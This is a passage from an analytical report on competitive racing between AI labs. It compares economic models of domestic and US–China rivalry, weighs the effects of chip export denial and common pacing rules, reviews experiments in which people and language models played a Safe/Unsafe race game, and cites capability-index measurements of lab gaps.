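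The prize and the sharing of danger reinforce each other. If the prize went to a random lab regardless of speed, the three labs would put only 0.33 percent of their compute into capability research, and the risk would be 12 percent. If each lab counted all the hazard it created but still competed for the prize, the research share would be 3.1 percent and the risk 33 percent. The labs reach 50 percent only when both forces are present.

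### What one careful lab can achieve

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent by itself, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the labs would get if the rule bound all three. A smaller cut also reduces the risk much less when only one lab makes it. If one lab cuts its research share to 10 percent, the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

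Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, when one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Gan finds that the response to a small step depends on the size of the prize. With N labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N−2) times the enterprise value, and speed up if it is worth less. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the ratio Gan assumes, so rivals do not react at all. With five labs the ratio would have to exceed 15 for rivals to slow down. The real ratio is hard to know, so a careful American lab could make its competitors either slower or faster.

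Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also has a disappointing effect in Gan's model. If every lab has to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the racing labs raise capability research to the remaining 75 percent. The risk falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, not to slow the race.

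Gan's common rule fixes the share of compute that each lab may use for research, a limit that would be hard to check from outside. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a more practical version, in which companies could automate their research only with models that had finished training some time before, perhaps nine months.

In the model, open publication would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, each would bear all the danger that its own research added, and the hurdle would fall to r. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some research private. Publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect that Gan's calculation leaves out. This is one place where the two races conflict, because sharing findings would ease competition between American labs but reduce the national lead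 unless the labs could keep the findings inside the country.

### How much the numbers can bear

Gan's inputs are scenario values that no one has estimated from the behaviour of real labs. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the number of labs come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, and works out how sensitive the prize must be to a head start for them to choose that. The 8.3 percent hurdle is therefore how strong the pressure would have to be for labs to race that fast despite that much danger, not evidence that real labs feel that much pressure.

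The results depend heavily on how much a head start affects the prize. At half the assumed sensitivity, the three labs put 8 percent of their compute into research, and the risk is 49 percent. At double the assumed sensitivity, they put in 95 percent, and the risk is 81 percent.

They also weaken if AI is less dangerous. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent risk at full speed, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, about 7 times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. A common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest for the prize then accounts for 44 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule, compared with 65 percent in the main case. (Both shares are averages, because the contest's contribution depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the shared danger.) Below a risk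 of about 12 percent, no value for the prize's sensitivity makes labs choose the assumed research share, because impatience and shared danger alone push them past it.

Even at 25 percent, racing labs go much faster than they would under a common rule. That conclusion deserves more confidence than any of the percentages, because it follows from two assumptions that are easy to accept, that a lab cares about beating its competitors and that it would not bear all the harm from a catastrophe.

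### When two firms can hold back without a rule

The labs in Gan's model each choose one pace for the whole period and cannot react to each other later, which is partly why a voluntary pledge collapses. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, with speeds ranging from a complete pause to full speed.

In their model, a safety line represents progress in making AI safe and in preparing institutions for it. The line advances at a steady rate, whatever the firms do. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the line. When that firm is above it, both firms face a risk that stays the same or grows with its distance from the line. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at the smaller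 rate β for each unit of its rival's. Racing adds one unit of capability per unit of time, and keeping level with the safety line adds g, which is less than one.

The two firms can settle into racing, or into pacing, which means advancing with the safety line. Which of these is stable depends on how the danger of racing compares with the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down. If both slow down together, each loses (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α. This gives three ranges:

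- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because even a joint slowdown isn't worth the lost growth.
- If the danger is between the two values, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm holds back if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If the danger is above (1 − g)α, racing stops being stable. The firm in front gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that never slows.

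In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which falls between them. Two level firms that pace together each earn 0.40 per unit of starting profit, compared with 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead earns only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival races. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone if the other is set on racing.

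Greater danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas Tan's suicide region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. The results differ because Tan's rival deploys even if the other player holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by the leader lowers the risk until the rival catches up, and the rival may then pause as well. Either model could describe the real labs, depending on whether a competitor would also pause if the leader did.

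A lead also has a different use in this model, because the leader can give it up in exchange for a safe future. In the pacing outcome, a leader close to the safety line lets the follower catch up, and then both advance with the line. A leader already far above the line keeps racing even when pacing is possible, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger for too long. A lab's lead over its rival therefore matters less if the lab is too far ahead of safety research.

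Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their progress. Labs test and use models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond. In the middle range of danger, pacing can last only if the delay is below a certain limit. With the values in the example and a constant danger of 0.9, that limit is about as long as a firm would need to raise its profit 3.4-fold by racing while its rival stood still. Pacing can last under any delay when the danger is very high, but when the danger is very low it cannot last however short the delay is.

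Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, report on their internal models. This partly conflicts with the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that openness can make a highly decisive race between states more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use what they learn to punish a rival that stops cooperating. Openness between labs probably helps only if they can respond to what they see and would rather coordinate their pace than win.

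The paper does not show that five American labs could restrain themselves, because its model has only two firms, and each can tell who broke the understanding. Safety advances at the same rate however much the firms spend on it, so the model covers excessive speed but not neglected safety research. On the other hand, the firms care only about their own profits, and restraint would be easier if executives also gave weight to the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

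### Where China fits into these incentives

None of these three models includes China's distance from the American frontier. Gan's hurdle depends on the number of domestic labs, their discount rate, the size of the prize and how much a head start helps to win it, and none of these changes if the best Chinese lab falls further behind. Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider how many competitors they have and what resources each holds, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms consider each other and the safety line. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but each country would then take the place of a firm, and the model would again leave out competition within each country.

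Chip denial could still affect the American labs indirectly. It might give them more chips, with the mixed effects described above. It might also increase the commercial prize by keeping Chinese companies out of foreign markets. If the prize grew from three to four times the enterprise value, the hurdle for three labs would rise from 8.3 to 9.3 percent a month under Gan's formula, and they would be less willing to wait.

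The economists chose to leave foreign rivals out of these models, so the models cannot prove that executives ignore China. A lab might hurry because of both Chinese and American competitors, in which case a longer US lead over China would reduce the pressure from Chinese competitors but not from American ones.

Treating the United States as one racer means setting N to 1 in Gan's formula. The first term becomes r, and the second, κ(N−1)π, becomes zero because there is no other lab to win the prize from. The hurdle is then 0.25 percent a month, the same as under a common rule. A race model with a single American player therefore assumes that the American labs already behave as if a common rule bound them, and leaves out the pressure that makes the hurdle for three racing labs 33 times higher.

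## Theory: national and domestic rivalry in one calculation

A leading American lab has followers at home and in China. Models in which countries race leave out the followers at home, and models in which firms race leave out the ones abroad. The margin formula, which sets a leader's safety equal to its margin divided by enmity, can cover both groups of followers. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between pairs of teams but don't work out that case. The extension to several rivals below is this report's own.

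### Several rivals at once

Suppose the leader's safety is s. A rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s minus its margin, so winning is worth about s − margin to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − enmity) × s. The rival gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than its margin divided by its enmity. Each rival therefore sets a ceiling on the leader's safety, and the leader has to stay under the lowest one:

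leader's safety = the smallest value of (margin ÷ enmity) across all rivals, capped at 1

The binding rival is the one with the smallest ratio, which may not be the closest rival. Each ratio uses the follower's enmity, which is how much it minds the leader winning. The ceiling set by a Chinese lab depends on how much that lab wants to prevent an American victory. American fear of China does not enter the formula directly. For simplicity, the examples use the same enmity in both directions.

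In this example, the nearest American competitor is 0.1 behind the leader, so it would have to give up a tenth of the full range of precautions to catch up. The best Chinese lab is 0.6 behind, and chip denial raises that national lead to 0.9. Enmity between the leader and the Chinese lab is 1, the highest value the model allows. The table gives the leader's safety, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that number.

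| American side | National lead 0.6 | National lead 0.9 | No Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unitary racer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Separate labs, domestic enmity 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Separate labs, domestic enmity 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Separate labs, domestic enmity 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If the United States is one racer, chip denial cuts the chance of disaster from 40 percent to 10 percent. If the American labs are as hostile to each other as to the Chinese lab, the chance is 90 percent with or without chip denial, and it stays there even if the Chinese lab is removed. With domestic enmity of 0.15, the highest level of safety the American competitor would tolerate from the leader is 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or 0.67. The longer lead from chip denial helps only until the leader reaches that level. With domestic enmity of 0.1, the American competitor would tolerate full safety,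 and the labs behave like a single racer.

Chip denial raises the leader's safety only while the Chinese lab is the binding rival. This requires

national lead ÷ Chinese enmity < domestic gap ÷ domestic enmity

for every American competitor, and the left side must also be below 1. In the example, domestic enmity has to be below about 0.17. An American lab would have to consider a domestic competitor's success no more than a sixth as bad as a disaster.

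With five American labs, a single hostile one close enough to the leader can cancel the benefit of chip denial, even if there is goodwill between the two leading labs. Suppose the nearest American competitor has enmity of 0.1, but another American lab, 0.2 behind the leader, has enmity of 1. The leader's safety is then 0.2 at either national lead.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a proposal that would lower domestic enmity directly, in which AI firms promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Under this pledge, a firm loses less when a competitor wins, because the winner keeps less. The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p × d), where p is the pledged share and d is how bad a firm considers the donations, on the same scale as enmity.

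If domestic enmity starts at 1 and d is 0.4, the American labs in the example would have to pledge about 89 percent of such profits before a longer national lead made the leader any safer. Bova and colleagues point out that firms may accept even a very large pledge more easily while the windfall seems remote. They find that firms often gain by joining, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. In their design the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so a version that had to include Chinese labs might never start. A clause among American labs alone would still reduce domestic enmity, which is the kind that matters here.

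The safety levels in the table are upper limits. Less careful outcomes can also be stable, because a follower that expects to lose anyway gives up nothing by lowering its safety, and the leader then has to lower its safety too. Nobody has converted months of lead into the model's units, so the table can't give a safety level for an actual gap of eight months. The formula is more useful for showing which quantities to compare than for predicting a level of risk.

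### How many racers remain

The example fixes the gaps between labs, whereas Armstrong and colleagues calculate averages for random capabilities. In those averages, removing China ends the danger if the United States is one player, but barely reduces it if there are five American labs. This is because the average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is 1 ÷ (n + 1). With enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals that gap, so the average chance of disaster is n ÷ (n + 1), or 67 percent for two teams, 83 percent for five and 86 percent for six.

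The formula does not apply to a single team, which takes every precaution because it has nobody to race. Counting several Chinese labs doesn't make their removal much more valuable. Removing five Chinese labs from a field of ten would lower the risk only from 91 to 83 percent.

Lower enmity doesn't change the pattern much. When every team's enmity is 0.5, removing the only rival cuts the risk from 42 percent to zero, while going from six teams to five cuts it from 72 to 67 percent.

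These averages treat every lab as equally likely to lead, which probably overstates the benefit of chip denial. If the Chinese lab's capability could be at most half the American maximum, it would rarely be one of the two front-runners. Removing it would lower the average risk, calculated by the same method, only from 83.6 to 83.3 percent. When many American labs are competing, removing the Chinese lab affects risk less the further behind it already is.

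### What American labs could do with twelve extra months

Enmity is hard to measure, but the two rivalries can be combined without measuring it. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a national lead can be represented as a limit on how long a common rule may delay the labs. Suppose the government will let the labs finish at most 12 months later than they would at full speed. The best common rule then has each lab put 7.7 percent of its compute into capability research instead of 50 percent. The labs finish after 30 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 47 percent.

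Without the rule, the labs still finish after 18 months and the chance stays at 75 percent, because no lab takes the extra 12 months into account. Those months lower the chance by 28 percentage points only if the labs coordinate. The result is similar with a slower takeoff of 36 months, where the rule cuts the chance from 75 to 43 percent.

This 12-month limit is different from the 12-month catch-up time in Gan's two-country model. The limit is how much later the American labs may finish, whereas the catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if they stopped completely. A leader that only slows down can delay its finish by more than the catch-up time, because it keeps advancing while the follower catches up. In that model, American labs that put 0.85 percent of their compute into research would finish after about 47 months, some 29 months later than at full speed, and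 the follower would draw level just as they finished.

When both countries' compute grows at the same rate, Gan's condition for keeping the lead indefinitely is that the leader puts at least as much effective compute into capability research as the follower does. This is because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy and must rely on its own research. The table combines that condition with the risks in Gan's model of racing labs, which Gan does not do.

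| Chinese research compute, relative to an American lab at full speed | Lowest research share under a common rule | Chance of catastrophe with the rule | Chance if American labs race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 25% | 66% | 75% |
| A fifth | 10% | 52% | 75% |
| A tenth | 5% | 40% | 75% |
| No Chinese rival | 0.06% | 6% | 75% |

Chip denial moves the United States down the table. Each step is valuable under a common rule, but without one the last column doesn't change, because the racing labs are already moving at least as fast as they need to to stay ahead of China. For instance, if the Chinese lab has half of American research compute, American labs would need to use 25 percent of their compute for research to stay ahead, and they use 50 percent.

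The figures cover only the danger that American labs create, and a Chinese lab racing against them would add more. A government would also be unwise to go to the limit, because the leader's advantage could then shrink almost to nothing, leaving it little time to respond to a surprise. Both points make the rule less attractive than it looks in the table, but neither gives racing labs a reason to slow down.

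In these calculations a longer lead therefore helps only through the government channel, by making a common rule cheaper for the country.

### Chips that stay at home

A longer lead could also make the domestic race worse, possibly because Nvidia may sell American labs the chips it cannot sell in China. This is an inference about the chip market, not an observed transfer, and it holds only if production is limited. Otherwise, Nvidia would make fewer chips and American labs would receive the same number as before.

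American regulators evidently think exports could divert chips from domestic buyers, since H200 exporters must certify that their sales won't delay American customers. But if exporters comply, refusing the licences would free few chips for American labs. Frontier labs also prefer chips newer than the H200. The argument that exports take chips from American labs is stronger for Blackwell-class chips, which those labs do want, or if older and newer chips compete for the same scarce memory and factory time.

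If extra chips reached American labs and every lab gained equally, the gaps between them would not change, and neither would the leader's safety in the extended formula. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources raise or lower the risk depending on whether the number of firms is above a critical level.

An unequal distribution of the extra chips could matter more. In the example with domestic enmity of 0.15, chip denial raises the leader's safety from 0.60 to 0.67. If the trailing American lab bought most of the extra chips and halved the domestic gap to 0.05, the leader's safety would fall to 0.33. If the leader bought most of them and widened the gap to 0.15, its safety would rise to 0.90. Chip denial could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which American lab was quicker to buy.

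The commercial prize could also grow if Chinese companies lost customers abroad. In Gan's model of labs, tripling the prize leads the three labs to put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows, and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent. Cutting the prize to a third lowers the research share to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent. Gan varies the prize to test the calibration and doesn't connect it to China.

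However, a Chinese lab that sells to the same customers is itself a competitor for the prize, so its departure would ease the race even as the prize grew. Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 10.6 percent a month with a Chinese lab as the fourth contestant and 8.3 percent with only the three American labs. The prize would have to grow from 3 to about 5.8 times a lab's basic enterprise value to offset that drop. Losing a competitor could therefore plausibly ease the race more than winning its customers would intensify it, provided the Chinese lab had been seriously competing for them. Chip denial that only slowed a Chinese lab would have a smaller effect on both the competition and the size of the prize.

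### Whether an outside threat brings peace inside

A close Chinese rival might also make American labs treat each other better, in which case a longer American lead would remove a reason for restraint. Sociologists and psychologists have long described a "group cohesion effect", in which conflict with outsiders makes members of a group fight each other less. Economists have since shown in models that self-interest alone can produce this effect.

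*Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster 2004) models people in groups of equal size. Each person divides a fixed amount of time between producing, helping the group take a larger share of everyone's output, and fighting other members over the group's share. When the contest between groups has higher stakes, or its outcome depends more on effort, people shift time to it from both production and the internal fight.

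In an invented example with two groups of five, each person spends 50 percent of their time on the internal fight, 25 percent on the external fight and 25 percent on production. If effort in the external fight comes to matter half as much, Münster's equations give shares of 57, 14 and 29 percent. The internal fight gets worse, as the argument about China predicts, but production also rises, and total time spent fighting falls from 75 to 71 percent.

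Münster and Staal (2011), in *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, reach a stronger result by changing the order of decisions. Each group first decides collectively how much every member must spend on the external fight. Members then decide individually how to divide what they have left between production and fighting each other. When little is left, each member gains more from putting another unit into production than into infighting. In equilibrium, groups always spend enough on the external fight that no infighting occurs.

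For example, suppose two groups of five have 10 units of resources in total, and output is proportional to the amount they put into production. The parameters can be set so that members never want to put more than 5 units into production. The groups then spend the other 5 fighting each other, with no infighting. If something outside the model cut the external fight to 2 units, production would stay at 5 and the 3 units released would all go into infighting. This version is the least favourable to chip denial, because a weaker outside contest only produces domestic conflict.

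Even in this case, total fighting does not increase, so neither model supports the claim that a weaker outside contest makes people fight more overall. An outside threat moves effort from one fight to the other and can take effort away from production. If safety work resembles production, which is a loose comparison, these models give no reason to want a close foreign rival.

The activities in these models are also hard to match with what AI labs do. In both models, resources used against outsiders cannot also be used against insiders. But a lab that trains a stronger model gains on Chinese and American competitors with the same chips. A threat from China therefore need not draw effort away from the domestic race, and could give a lab another reason to speed up. The models are a better fit for activities aimed at only one group of rivals. For instance, American labs might share information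 about Chinese attempts to copy their models without giving each other a commercial advantage.

A national lead is also hard to represent in these models because their groups are equal in size and strength. A contest with a distant follower might matter less to the leader, as the example assumes, but Münster does not model that case.

The labs also lack a way to decide together. Münster and Staal find that peace inside a group usually survives when members individually choose their effort against outsiders. It breaks down when members have strong incentives to fight each other and the group cannot enforce contributions to that effort. The American labs have large sums at stake among themselves, and no American authority currently sets how much each must contribute to a contest with China.

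The order of internal and external contests also matters. *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2024) compares groups that fight outsiders first, insiders first, or both at once. It begins with the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, who fought the Communists before resisting Japan in the 1930s, then agreed to a truce with the Communists after 1937.

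Two equal groups waste the least if they settle the contest between them before their internal contests. When each group chooses its own order, however, both fight the two contests at once, and no other order wastes more. A group with several members facing a single opponent does best to unite against the opponent first, which it can do if a leader sets the order for the group. The American labs' position resembles fighting both contests at once. A government could change that by making them coordinate, but it would be imposing something close to a common rule.

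Allies may also turn on each other once the outside contest is over. *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (Max Planck Society, 2012) describes an experiment in which people formed alliances, fought an enemy and then competed over the spoils. Former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. During the conflict, the allies together put in only half as much effort as their enemy.

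A national lead so long that American labs considered the race with China won might have a similar effect, turning the labs against each other over the market. This would matter most if the labs had been cooperating against China, because otherwise they would have no solidarity to lose. American labs already compete for the same customers and staff, so the end of the race with China would leave much of their rivalry unchanged.

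## Controlled experiments: people and AI models playing race games

Race models show what players would do if they understood the game and pursued their own interests. Two experiments published in 2026 recorded what people and AI models did in a simple race. Both used a game derived from the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, co-wrote all three papers, so the two experiments are not independent checks on each other.

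### Safe or Unsafe

Two companies race to develop a technology. In every round, each chooses Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The companies also divide 4 points of income in proportion to their speed that round, and a company that chooses Safe pays 1 point for its precautions. Each earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 points and the Safe one 0.6.

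From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race takes nine rounds on average and nobody knows when it will end. The company furthest ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are level. Unsafe choices raise the risk of a setback that wipes out everything the company earned in the race, though a company that finishes behind does not face this risk. The risk is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner that chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40 percent chance of a setback.

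In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two that always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. At 60 and 90 percent, they would do much better if both always chose Safe. But against a rival that always chooses Safe, a company wins the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, at a risk of 10 percent even when the maximum is 90 percent.

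Han and colleagues used mathematics and simulations to analyse an earlier version of the game, with players who copy whoever earns more. They found a range of risks where everyone would be better off if all were careful, but copying makes them all reckless. If the prize is far larger than the income from each round and Unsafe is 1.5 times as fast as Safe, the range runs from a 33 percent to a 78 percent risk of setback for a player that is always Unsafe. With five teams, the upper end rises to 94 percent, because a larger field is more likely to contain a reckless team that wins. The same formula gives 95 percent for six teams, so here too removing one of six labs changes little.

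### What people did

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each represented a company racing one other participant for "technological supremacy", and the 100-point prize was worth £2. The experimenters set each pair's maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent.

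The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both settings. At 10 percent, a setting the experimenters added later, the figure was 64 percent, about a third of a standard deviation higher. People's choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they raced.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's last move. The odds of an Unsafe move were 2.4 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. If the chance of an Unsafe move were 50 percent after a Safe one, it would be about 70 percent after an Unsafe one.

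The evidence that players copy their rivals is weaker than it appears in the main analysis. Two habitually reckless players can look as if they are copying each other. The experimenters also ran the type of analysis they had preregistered, which accounts for this by allowing some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. The estimated effect of the rival's move was then less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

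The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When the experimenters analyzed position without considering how it combined with the previous moves, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe. Position had the expected effect only after both players had chosen Safe, when each further step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the experimenters left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

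One problem is that players take the lead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many of the most reckless people. The rules also reward recklessness in players who are far behind. A player with no hope of winning earns more in each round from Unsafe and will never face the setback, whereas a lab that is far behind in a real race can still cause a disaster. It is surprising that falling behind did not have a stronger effect.

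### What language models did

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models playing the same game with the people in the first experiment. Each model played both companies. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Three small Gemini models from Google ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

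GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but people varied much more than any one model did. A clustering program sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven typical patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is roughly the strategy that would earn a cooperating pair the most. People's choices changed much less with the risk.

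The models' caution also depended heavily on the prompt. Pham and colleagues told some models how much risk the company's executive would accept, using six levels from cautious to risk-seeking. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older Chinese model, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models probably do better, but the researchers did not give them that test.

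Races with three to five companies are closer to the American situation. Pham and colleagues ran 180 of them, using only the two OpenAI nano models.

| Model | Two companies | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

The table gives the share of Unsafe choices, averaged over the three risk settings. The share did not rise steadily with the number of companies, though GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe far more often in the larger races than against a single rival. That jump may have little to do with rivalry. However many companies are racing, they divide only 4 points a round, and each company that chooses Safe loses 1 point, so five companies that all choose Safe end the round down 0.2 points each. Partly for this reason, Pham and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the number of competitors. The two-company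 races also came from a separate run.

Of the two models, only GPT-5-nano's choices varied much with its position in the race. It chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 87 percent of the time in last place and 84 percent in the lead. When the prompt described a risk-seeking executive, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that the companies already inclined to choose Unsafe had moved to the front, a difficulty that also affects the human data.

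### Lagging labs and lagging countries

For the American labs, the copying matters more than the effect of position. If executives copy a competitor's last move as these volunteers did, a fast release by one American lab will put pressure on the others however far behind China is. Visible restraint could spread the same way. But each volunteer had only one rival, so the results can't show which rival a lab would copy if one were a month behind and another a year behind.

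Chip denial puts Chinese labs in the position of the player who is behind. The experiment is weak evidence that they would then take more risks, as the capable laggard does in the model by Stafford and colleagues. It provides little evidence about a laggard with no prospect of catching up, which is the position the strictest chip controls aim to create, because both players started level and the leader could gain at most half a step in each round.

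Several features of the game limit what either experiment can show about real labs. The prize was £2, and nobody knows whether people gamble the same way with a company's future or other people's lives. The participants were mostly young, and 44 percent of them were South African. No player suffered from a rival's setback, although much of the pressure in Gan's model comes from the harm that labs do to each other and to everyone else. When Han and colleagues made a setback wipe out the careful teams' earnings too, the range of dangerous races stayed the same for a large prize, because a losing team had little income to lose. That explanation would not apply to a catastrophe that killed people.

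### The missing experiment

Neither experiment groups the companies into countries, but research on other contests gives some idea of what might happen if one did. In *Contests within and between groups* (Bhattacharya and Rampal, 2024), people first competed inside their group and then helped it compete against another. Every member of the winning group received a reward, and those who had won the internal contest received more. When the rules of the second contest favoured one group, its members competed harder against each other in the first. A likely reason is that a high rank inside a group is worth more if the group will probably win. By analogy, a long national lead could make American labs compete harder with each other. Infighting also increases in Münster and Staal's model when the outside contest weakens.

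A shared nationality may not make rivals less aggressive either. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) had nearly 13,000 people in 51 countries play a game in which an attacker spends money to seize a defender's money and the defender spends money to keep it. People spent slightly more against compatriots than against foreigners, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In a British follow-up, participants also entrusted more money to compatriots than to foreigners. American labs could therefore be more willing to share security information with each other than with a Chinese lab and still compete with each other more fiercely.

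A direct test would place companies inside two countries and vary the gap between the countries at random. For example, six people could each run a company, three in each country, and the experimenters would give one country a head start of 0, 2 or 6 steps. A company that always chose Unsafe would need four rounds to make up 2 steps on a rival that always chose Safe. It would need twelve rounds to make up 6 steps, and most races are shorter than that. Within the leading country, the experimenters would separately randomize whether all three companies started level or one started 2 steps ahead of the others. Because these gaps would not result from the players' own Unsafe choices, the comparison would avoid the problem that spoils the existing data on position.

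Two rules would also need to change. A setback for the winner should wipe out the earnings of all six players. Part of the prize should go to the winning company and part to every company in its country, since otherwise the countries would be only labels. Some groups could play the same game with no mention of countries, to measure how much the country labels alone affect play.

The main result would be how often the three companies in the leading country choose Unsafe at each national head start. If a country behaves like one racer, its companies should choose Unsafe less often as the head start grows, even when all three start level. If companies respond mainly to their nearest domestic competitor, a longer head start should make them more careful only when one company is also clearly ahead at home. If the pattern Bhattacharya and Rampal found carries over, all three should choose Unsafe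 more often as the head start grows.

In half of the groups, the three leading companies could also vote before the race starts on a binding rule to choose Safe for the first four rounds. This would test the government channel separately.

It might also matter which companies compete with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated Han's game with companies that each competed with only some of the others. Limiting every company to the same small number of rivals changed little, but recklessness became much rarer when a few companies had far more rivals than the rest. A later version of the experiment could let the leading lab in each country compete with everyone and the smaller labs compete only with labs in their own country.

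The study would have to be large. Players in the same race influence each other, so each race counts as one observation. Detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, about the difference between the 10 and 60 percent risk settings, would take roughly 135 races for each combination of national and domestic gaps. Six combinations would require nearly 5,000 people, though averaging over the players in each race would reduce the noise and perhaps the number needed. Language models could cheaply play thousands of trial races to find flaws in the rules, but their behaviour varies too little to make them good substitutes for people.

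## Measurements: how far apart the labs and the countries are

In the extended margin formula, chip denial makes the leading American lab safer only while a Chinese lab is the binding rival. Whether a Chinese lab is the binding rival depends on enmity, which nobody has measured, and on the domestic gap and the national lead, which several research groups have measured.

### The gap between the leading American labs

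Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. The previous record, 169, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so:

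gap in months = gap in points × 12 ÷ 14

Anthropic's five-point lead was therefore worth about 4.3 months of progress. It lasted about a week, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The two models now top the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both on Epoch's real tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

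The conversion from points to months is rough. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months. At that pace of 24 points a year, five points equal only 2.5 months. The scores also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below its later score, probably because Epoch recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks and models.

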